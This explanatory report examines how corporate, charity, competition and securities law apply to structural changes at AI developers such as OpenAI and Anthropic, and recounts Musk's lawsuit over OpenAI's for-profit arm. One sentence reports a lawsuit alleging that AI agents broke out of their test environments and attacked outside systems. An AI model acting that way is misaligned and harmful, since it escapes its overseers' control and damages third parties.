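# Changes in the structure of AI companies and whether existing law protects the public interest

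## How the law can reach a change in an AI organisation's structure

A structural change is a change in an organisation's legal form, ownership, control or binding purpose. The term covers a charity turning its laboratory into a company with shareholders, but not a company launching a product or rewriting its safety policy. The organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have made structural changes repeatedly over about ten years. Outsiders have reason to care because several of these organisations promised to work for humanity as a whole.

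OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners and must use its assets for its stated charitable purpose. Since October 2025 its business has been run through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a PBC, with a trust that elects most of its board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of these structures for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) finds that the leading companies all start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives. She concludes that they all still settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. If she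 is right, it matters a lot whether anyone outside a company can hold it to the structure it chose.

The changes come in six main forms. A charity can add a for-profit arm, as OpenAI did in 2019; Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, argue that the design of that arm kept the charity's purpose first. A company can become a public benefit corporation (PBC), or give up that status as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did. A partner can buy a minority stake and gain some influence with it. Microsoft, for example, held 27% of OpenAI's for-profit business after the 2025 reorganisation (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, so the start-up formally continues to exist. Two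 companies can merge. A private company can also list its shares on a stock market, which brings in thousands of new owners.

Four bodies of law bear on these events. Legislators and judges made each for some other purpose, and different people can sue under each.

### Corporate law

In the United States, each state sets its own corporate law, and a company chooses the state in which it incorporates. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have chosen Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, moved its incorporation to Texas, but some shareholder advocates want OpenAI and Anthropic to stay in Delaware because it protects shareholders' access to the courts.

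Corporate law protects the company and, through it, its stockholders. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, which applies to almost any structural change because the board has to decide on it. Stockholders enforce the duty by suing, either for their own loss or on the company's behalf. In Delaware they sue in the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges can halt a deal, occasionally unwind one, or award damages. Customers and concerned citizens can't sue to enforce the duty because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

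The duty constrains directors most when the board of an ordinary company sells control. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and judges examine the sale process more closely than usual. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, but refusing an offer so far above the company's estimated worth would have breached their duties.

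Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and the form frees directors from that single aim. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests against the welfare of people whom the company significantly affects and against whatever public benefit the company has named in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The section does not rank these interests or specify how much weight each should receive.

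The public also has no claim under section 365(b), because directors have no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to stockholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if there is no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones, so a stockholder who won a balancing case could usually hope for a court order but not damages from the directors.

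Section 367 limits which stockholders can bring such a case. On the day they sue, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company has shares on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For the leading AI companies, the difference is very large. In a private PBC worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, which only founders, large funds and corporate partners are likely to hold. If the same company were listed, plaintiffs would need only $2 million of stock, or 0.0004% of the company. So a stock market listing, which many people expect to weaken a company's mission, also lets far more stockholders sue over that mission. Section 366 gives them a little evidence to use, because the company must send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. But the board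 sets the objectives and standards for that statement, and the company need not publish it unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had gone public or planned to by 2026, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a briefing by the law firm Weil. No court had ruled on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on its board. An independent committee of directors negotiated convertible debt that would raise the investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders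 sued the committee for breach of duty and the investors for helping. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors cannot have a duty simply to get stockholders the best value, because they must balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

The judge left open whether courts should examine sales of control in a PBC more strictly than other decisions, because section 365(b) was enough to decide the case. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only that it had not tested the market properly, which is a complaint about price. The ruling therefore gives substantial protection to a board that rejects a high bid for the sake of its mission, but also to one that puts price ahead of the mission.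 Delaware's courts had still not decided a claim that directors gave the public benefit too little weight, and a stockholder who brought one would face the same lenient test that defeated these plaintiffs.

A paper summarised on LexBlog argues that Delaware designed the PBC for profit-making companies that add a public purpose, so its protections shield directors who depart from profit for the sake of the mission. Because OpenAI began with a mission and added profit, the same protections shield its directors when they depart from the mission. The paper also argues that a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity gives a judge no benchmark for assessing how directors balance it against profit. Both points follow fairly directly from the wording of section 365, though a company can write stricter duties into its own certificate.

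One provision, section 363, bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation outright from merging with a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) made it a nonstock corporation, so any conversion had to be done another way.

### Charity law

The law protects the tie between a charity's assets and its purpose, rather than the interests of stockholders, which a charity does not have. According to the California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities*, charities receive tax exemption and a special legal status in return for the benefits they provide. As a condition, their property can never go to anything but their charitable purpose. In a ruling quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*, California's Supreme Court treated everything that a purely charitable corporation owns as held in trust for its stated purposes, even where donors attached no conditions,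 and called such property "irrevocably dedicated". Under section 5820 of the California Corporations Code, amending a charity's articles, even to change its purpose, does not by itself lift the restrictions on property it already holds in trust.

Directors breach charity law if they misuse a charity's assets or neglect its purpose. A change of structure is not in itself a breach, and a charity may sell its business to a commercial buyer if it gets fair value and spends the proceeds on its purpose. Some states require notice or consent before some of these sales, mostly sales of hospitals.

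The chief enforcer of charity law is the attorney general, the chief law officer of a state. The ALI Adviser, a blog of the American Law Institute, explains why in an excerpt from the institute's draft restatement of charity law. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who can take a bad trustee to court, but a trust for the relief of poverty has none. English courts therefore let the Crown's senior lawyer act for the public, the trust's ultimate beneficiary, and US states inherited the arrangement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". More than one state can have authority over the same charity. California's statute covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*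 (2025) with OpenAI invokes it against a Delaware corporation.

An attorney general can investigate, subpoena documents and witnesses, and intervene in any case that involves charitable assets. But according to the draft restatement, the office may not substitute its own judgement for the directors' on matters within their discretion, and its formal power is to ask a court for an order. Attorneys general do much of their work through informal negotiation, using the threat of a lawsuit to persuade the organisation.

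Who else may sue varies by state. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lists the corporation itself, its members suing in its name, its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general grants "relator" status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. Members of the public are not on the list. Those listed can ask a court to stop a breach, correct it or award damages, but the section restricts when a court may rescind a contract, so a challenge is less effective after investors have signed.

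California's Supreme Court has strengthened the position of charity directors by letting those who sue their fellow directors continue the case after losing their seats. Debra Turner, a director of a charitable foundation, sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. At the next election they renominated one another but not her, then argued that she could no longer sue because she was no longer a director. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) rejected the argument for a unanimous court because such a rule would let accused directors end a case by removing the person who brought it. She reasoned that insiders know things the state does not, and that the legislature had meant them to sue. The decision concerns California's own nonprofit statute, and a charity formed in Delaware is governed by Delaware's rules on such points.

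This power is much stronger than what a PBC's stockholders have. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, argued to the two attorneys general that under the old structure OpenAI had to put its mission above commercial interests and they could enforce that duty, whereas a PBC has no such duty by default.

### Competition law

Competition law protects customers from the loss of competition in a market. It applies to changes in company structure through merger control, which lets competition authorities review, and sometimes block, deals that combine businesses. Buying a minority stake can be enough to trigger a review if it brings sufficient influence, though the tests differ between the United States, Britain and the European Union. A reorganisation inside a single company does not combine businesses, so competition authorities ordinarily have no grounds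 to review a charity becoming a PBC or a PBC dropping its status.

When competition authorities review a deal, they ask whether it is likely to harm competition. US law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the British and European tests are similar. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice must persuade a court to block a deal, while the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission can prohibit one themselves, subject to appeal. All of them can instead accept conditions, such as the sale of a business. US states can also sue, as can private parties whom the loss of competition would injure.

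Competition authorities can consider safety in this analysis only indirectly, as part of the quality they assess alongside price. If two AI developers competed for customers by being safer, the loss of that competition could count against a merger between them. People who worry that AI companies are racing each other into carelessness might welcome a merger that slowed the race, but a competition authority would see that slowing as the harm.

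### Securities law

Securities law protects investors by requiring disclosure. A company that offers shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its finances, its risks and who controls it, and must keep reporting afterwards. The SEC's staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the company's structure is wise or its mission safe, and the company is forbidden to tell buyers that the SEC has approved the merits of its shares. If the filing is misleading, the SEC can stop the offering or seek penalties, and investors can sue for their losses.

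Disclosure still has some value. Lévesque notes that Anthropic, in its amended filing of November 2026, publicly reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. Private companies have no such duty to the public, and most of the structural changes at AI companies happened while they were private. Statements in a prospectus are also not necessarily binding. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, according to ABC News, but the motto had no legal force.

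### What counts as the public interest

"The public interest" means something different in each of these fields. In charity law it is the public's interest in charitable assets being used for their purpose. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Protection of charitable assets; attorney general's authority* directs the attorney general to represent "the public interest in the protection of charitable assets". This interest does not cover every effect a charity's work might have on the world. In merger control it is mostly consumers' interest in competition, although British ministers can also intervene on a short list of other grounds, including media plurality and financial stability. In securities law it is investors' interest in honest information. Ordinary corporate law has no separate public interest to protect, and a public benefit corporation's public benefit is whatever its certificate of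 incorporation says it is.

None of the four makes danger from AI a ground for review. The simplest explanation is that they are old and general. Charity supervision descends from the English Crown, the main US merger statute dates from 1914 and the securities statute from 1933, and all of them apply regardless of industry. Legislators have usually controlled dangerous activities, such as banking and nuclear power, through separate statutes that require a licence and set up a regulator. No such statute governs who may own or control an AI developer. The nearest equivalent is investment screening. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers of large stakes in certain AI businesses to notify the government, which can block the purchase only on national security grounds.

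The law can therefore take account of the risk only through words that the organisations wrote themselves. Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's nonprofit has a similarly broad purpose. An enforcer can use these commitments, but how well they protect the public depends on what a few founders chose to write down and how easily their successors can change it.

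Some groups now challenge AI companies' conduct instead of their structure. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law, a broad statute on business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with alleged incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems. The defendants include both Alphabet's ordinary subsidiary and the two PBCs.

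### Leaving structure to owners, or overseeing it

There is a serious case for letting owners and directors decide how an AI company is structured. Training and running AI systems costs so much that developers must keep raising capital, and investors care about a company's legal structure. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, the funding would have become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. Review is also slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Delaware's attorney general opened her inquiry into OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024 and closed it on 28 October 2025. And nobody yet knows which structure suits an AI developer. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's profit cap, the limit it once set on investors' returns, were both new, and a regulator working from a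 fixed list of approved structures might have rejected them.

In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise a concern about accountability at companies that give self-appointed guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Fortune counts only three for-profit structures that have ever done this: one failed spectacularly, one has already been through a crisis, and the third is Anthropic. According to Governance Intelligence's summary, Fried and Reiter argue that boards accountable to nobody in particular can destabilise a company, especially when its mission is broad and hard to measure. Three companies are weak evidence for a general rule, but the concern does not depend on the number of cases. It also applies to public overseers, who would have to interpret the same vague missions.

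The capital argument, however, is weaker than it seems. Investors wrote the conversion term into the $6.6 billion deal, so it is evidence of what they could extract rather than of what the public needed. Owners bear the losses if a company fails commercially, so they have good reason to choose a workable structure. But they do not bear most of the losses if its technology seriously harms strangers, who have no vote and, under nearly all the rules above, no standing. If the company was once a charity, the public has also already paid, through tax exemption, for a promise about where the assets would go.

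Oversight aimed at shareholders might still miss other sources of pressure on a company. The *Harvard Law Review* survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when the bigger threat to a private company's mission may come from other groups in the technology industry around it. Reviewers of a company's structure therefore have to look at who can put pressure on the board, which the share register may not show.

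### Five questions for reading the cases

How much protection the law gives in practice is clear only from particular cases, and five questions help to compare them. Did anyone outside the organisation hear of the change beforehand? What test did the law apply to it? Who could sue? What could a court or agency order? Did the enforcer have the staff and information to use its powers?

Enforcers need early notice because most remedies become more limited once a deal has closed and money has moved. Large mergers in the United States and the European Union require a filing in advance, but a charity's reorganisation may not. Delaware's attorney general began her review of OpenAI "in reaction to news" of its plans, according to her office. The legal test then determines what an enforcer can argue, so a deal could pass tests of fair price, competition and disclosure and still leave a dangerous technology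 under worse control.

Standing and remedy need to be checked separately because a person can have one without the other. Even someone with both can lose by missing the deadline to sue. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it over its shift toward profit, and in May 2026 a federal jury found that he had filed too late. Escobar notes in *How Mission-Driven Corporations Are Reshaping Corporate Governance* that this outcome left the substance of OpenAI's mission unexamined.

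Strong legal powers most often fail in practice because enforcers lack staff and information. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (ProMarket, 2024) describes state attorneys general as "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. California's attorney general told the court in the Turner case that he could not alone police more than 110,000 registered charities holding over $850 billion. States can partly make up for the lack of staff by paying outside experts, or having the nonprofit pay them. Delaware hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis to examine OpenAI's plan, and California's agreement makes OpenAI's nonprofit pay for the experts the state brings in to review certain later transactions. Missing information is harder to fix with money, and California's attorney general recorded in the same agreement that he was "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI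 had told him.

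## OpenAI's 2019 for-profit arm and Elon Musk's lawsuit over it

OpenAI made its first structural change in March 2019, when the nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over the change in 2024, and a jury heard the case in the spring of 2026. By then investors had put many billions of dollars into the business, and OpenAI had reorganised it a second time.

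Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They had agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest neutral account of what followed, setting out the undisputed facts. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, partly in quarterly payments of $5 million and partly as office rent. OpenAI (2025), asking the judge to end the case before trial, put the charitable contributions it received in those years at about $133 million in total, so Musk supplied more than a quarter.

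By 2017 the founders thought AGI would cost much more than donors would give, and they disagreed about what to do. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". In September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

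### How the capped-profit company worked

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest for a share of the profits but don't manage anything. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, so the nonprofit's board had the final say. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, notes that Microsoft and the other backers had no vote on management decisions.

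An OpenAI representative testified that the nonprofit then transferred all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side. The nonprofit kept control of the company and a claim on profits above a certain level.

That level was the profit cap. OpenAI announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. A $1 billion stake on those terms could have returned up to $100 billion, and any profit beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit. Microsoft accepted a lower multiple when it invested in July 2019, and lower ones again later. The District Court's order gives the terms of its three main investments:

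| Date | Microsoft put in | Most it could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The 20% yearly increase in the 2023 deal's limit matters more than the multiple. If the increases compound, the $60 billion limit passes $120 billion with the fourth increase and reaches about $370 billion with the tenth. Very few investments grow by 20% a year for a decade, so a limit that grows that fast would rarely reduce what an investor receives.

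The cap for the partnership as a whole was also very high. According to the same testimony, OpenAI set it "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive its share of the remaining profits only after that. So the cap protected the public only if OpenAI built AGI and became perhaps the most profitable company in history. In any more ordinary success, investors and employees would take the profits and the nonprofit would get little or nothing from this part of the arrangement. Altman described it rather differently to Musk in March 2019, writing that all the investors understood "that they should never expect a profit".

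OpenAI also limited what Microsoft could use. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, and the companies widened its rights in 2021 and 2023. But OpenAI excluded AGI from the licence, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. This gave a handful of directors with no duty to investors the formal power to cut the largest investor off from the most valuable product, but the limit would work only if the board could make that decision and stay in office.

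### Why nobody outside reviewed it

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's order recounts the events of 2018 and 2019 in detail, including individual emails, but mentions no notice to the attorney general of California or Delaware and no review by any regulator. OpenAI announced the for-profit arm on 11 March 2019, after forming it.

The law gave regulators few ways to intervene. Merger control did not apply because the nonprofit was creating its own subsidiary, and OpenAI was not selling shares to the public. The closest fit was a charity law, section 5913 of the California Corporations Code, which requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it transfers substantially all its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. But the section addresses charities formed in California, and OpenAI's was formed in Delaware. The judge later applied another section of the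 same code to OpenAI because its assets and work were in California, so someone could have argued that the notice rule applied too, but nobody tested this at the time.

If an official had reviewed the transfer, they would probably have asked what the charity was getting for its intellectual property and whether anyone independent had valued it. These questions are routine when a charity sells assets, and they are much easier to answer before the staff and code have moved to the for-profit arm.

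OpenAI also changed its purpose soon afterwards. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning publish it for others to use. In April 2020 it amended the certificate to say it would seek to "distribute" the technology instead. Under California law, an amendment does not release property a charity already holds from its earlier purpose. The older wording might therefore still have governed what OpenAI built before 2020, but no court has ruled on that.

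### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive because it had concluded that he had not been candid with it. The investors had no vote, and the board didn't need their consent.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, lost their board seats when he returned, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts.

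The 2019 transfer largely explains why the board lost. The nonprofit had kept the right to hire and fire the chief executive, but the employees worked for a company whose profits they shared, and they trained its models on computers supplied by Microsoft. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled very little. An attorney general could not realistically have used charity law to make several hundred researchers stay, because employees may resign and a business partner may offer them work.

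The episode also weakened the nonprofit's position. Meyer reports that it shook investors, who told Altman they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk. OpenAI's leaders then planned a conventional company that the nonprofit would not control. Musk first asked a federal judge to stop this plan.

### The refusal of an injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's objections. He filed again in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims, including breach of contract and racketeering. In November he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen OpenAI's plans until a trial. Judges grant these sparingly. The person asking usually has to show that they are likely to win at trial, that without the injunction they would suffer harm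 that money could not repair, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025. Three of his four grounds failed outright. She saw no evidence that OpenAI had barred its investors from funding rivals, as he claimed. He also objected to people tied to Microsoft sitting on OpenAI's board, but they had left before he sued. He lacked standing to accuse OpenAI's directors of self-dealing because he no longer had any role at OpenAI. The Turner ruling did not help him, because he had given up his board seat six years before he sued.

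The fourth ground was that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk and OpenAI had never signed a gift agreement, so he relied on emails, including the September 2017 exchange. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. She called his chance of proving a trust "a toss-up".

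She added that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and she offered a fast trial in autumn 2025. Michael Dorff, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk because directors who pushed a conversion through could be personally liable if a court later found it illegal. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, however, doubted that a trust existed. She told Meyer that without a binding contract, a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent can't choose a grown child's career.

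The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan without any argument over standing, but neither joined Musk's challenge. Delaware's attorney general filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting neither side, in which she told the judge that she was already reviewing OpenAI's plans and had the authority to do so under Delaware law. California's attorney general, whom Musk had named as a defendant, asked to be dismissed from the case. Both states negotiated directly with OpenAI and reached agreements with it in October 2025. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October, six months before Musk's trial began.

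### Whether a donor can sue

In the same month, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. It first argued that Musk himself had never given OpenAI the money. Some of his payments had gone through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity's or Vanguard's. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money and can only advise on where it goes. Other payments went through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue his fund over its fees.

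Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. Pinkert had complained about fees, which he never had a right to advise on. Musk had used his right to advise on grants, the funds had followed his advice, and he was suing the charity that received the money. She wrote that ruling against him would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Much American giving now passes through funds like these, so this ruling may be the most useful part of the case for other donors.

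OpenAI also argued that donors can't enforce charitable trusts at all, however they give. That was the traditional rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1959, expressly excluded donors from those who could sue. The third edition lets them sue, but OpenAI said that no California court had adopted the change and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. The judge answered that California's courts had long treated the restatements as part of the state's trust law and had moved on to the newer edition. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court had let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue, partly because the attorney general could not do all the enforcement. In 2005 an appeals court had let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship that the donor had endowed.

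Her reading is reasonable but not secure. The donor in the 2005 case had written conditions, including one that sent the money to another medical school if the university broke them, whereas Musk had emails. California's Supreme Court has not ruled on whether making a gift is enough to give a donor the right to sue, and a federal trial judge's view of state law does not bind that court.

The parties also disputed what Musk had given the money for. Under the restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for something specific, such as medical research, does. OpenAI pointed to tax filings and audited accounts in which it had reported no restricted gifts. Musk said he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence could support either side, so she left the question for trial.

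She also refused to end the case over its timing. The limit for fraud was three years, so Musk, who filed in August 2024, would be too late if he had discovered the facts, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI had a long list of things he had known by then:

- He testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled".
- Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019.
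- In March 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
- In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him only part of what was happening. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had given Musk the details of the cap or told him that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

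The lawsuit let Musk's lawyers demand private papers, some of which were damaging. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote in his notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit with a social mission) three months later, "then it was a lie". In an email in early 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Partly because of that email, the judge let a jury consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped with a breach.

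### What Musk asked for

Musk changed the remedy he sought three weeks before the trial, for reasons that show how awkward a donor's position is. In January 2026 he had asked for money. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share, then by the part of that share he credited to Musk's contributions, and arrived at well over $100 billion. As OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a filing that April, the nonprofit would have paid this to Musk himself, even though the suit was meant to rescue the charity.

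On 7 April Musk dropped that request. He now wanted the defendants, including Microsoft, to return their gains to the nonprofit. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the October 2025 recapitalisation and keep OpenAI's future deals and products under court supervision.

OpenAI objected that this was a different lawsuit. A claim for money on the charity's behalf is a derivative claim, and the judge had already dismissed Musk's derivative claims because he lacked standing. OpenAI also cited section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, under which only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. And it argued that a judge who supervised every future financing would displace the two attorneys general, who had spent more than a year on their review. Musk's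 own expert on nonprofits had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but the earlier ones.

The objections are self-interested, but they point to a real difficulty, which Musk still faced after winning on standing. A donor who asks for money for himself looks like a disappointed investor, and one who asks for it for the charity is claiming a power that the law mostly gives to insiders and the state.

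### OpenAI's case

OpenAI mainly argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman said Musk had known about the for-profit plans, had wanted to control the company himself, and had stopped funding OpenAI when they refused him control. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. In February 2025, during the case, he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI rejected. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI described him as "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader".

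Some of this is persuasive. The nonprofit never stopped being a nonprofit, and its 2015 certificate did not forbid it to own a company. The open-source commitment included the words "when applicable". Musk's Tesla proposal is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he would accept only a pure charity. The weak point is the founders' assurances of 2017 and early 2018. Altman and Brockman told a major donor, who had just threatened to stop donating, that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, and Brockman's private notes suggest that he doubted this even as he said it. A jury might have decided whether this was a legally binding promise or only an evasive one.

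Musk competed with OpenAI through his company xAI, which is relevant to his motive but not to whether OpenAI broke its duties. It is also relevant to the remedy, because most of what he asked for in April would also have hurt OpenAI as a competitor.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Four claims had been ready for trial that month, and two went to the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one should in fairness give back. The jury was advisory, so the judge would consider its verdict but decide the case herself. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial over whether AI damages humanity,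 but "that is not this trial".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's side replied that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That reply hardly addresses Molo's objection, which was about who controls the charity's work and what the work is for. A charity can become very rich while losing its say over both.

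On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment ended the profit cap. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough well before then. The judge had begun hearing evidence on remedies while they deliberated, and Wazzan was explaining a figure of $134 billion when the clerk interrupted with the verdict. The judge adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

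Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his complaint that it rewards anyone who can keep a conversion quiet for a few years. However, the time limit starts running only when the person suing learns of the wrong or has good reason to look into it, so a conversion that stayed secret would not trigger it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the result when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", since the jury's only finding was about timing. Musk's complaint still has some merit, because a donor can know enough for the time limit to start without knowing the terms that matter most. OpenAI told the public in 2019 that it had a for-profit arm with capped returns, but the $250 billion figure and the extent of the transfer came out through the lawsuit.

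### What no court decided

No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, so it is unknown whether OpenAI breached one when it moved its staff and intellectual property in 2019, when it raised Microsoft's limits in 2023, or at any other time. The jury did not consider whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The judge never ruled on whether a donor could have the recapitalisation undone. She had put Musk's competition-law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims into a second phase of the case.

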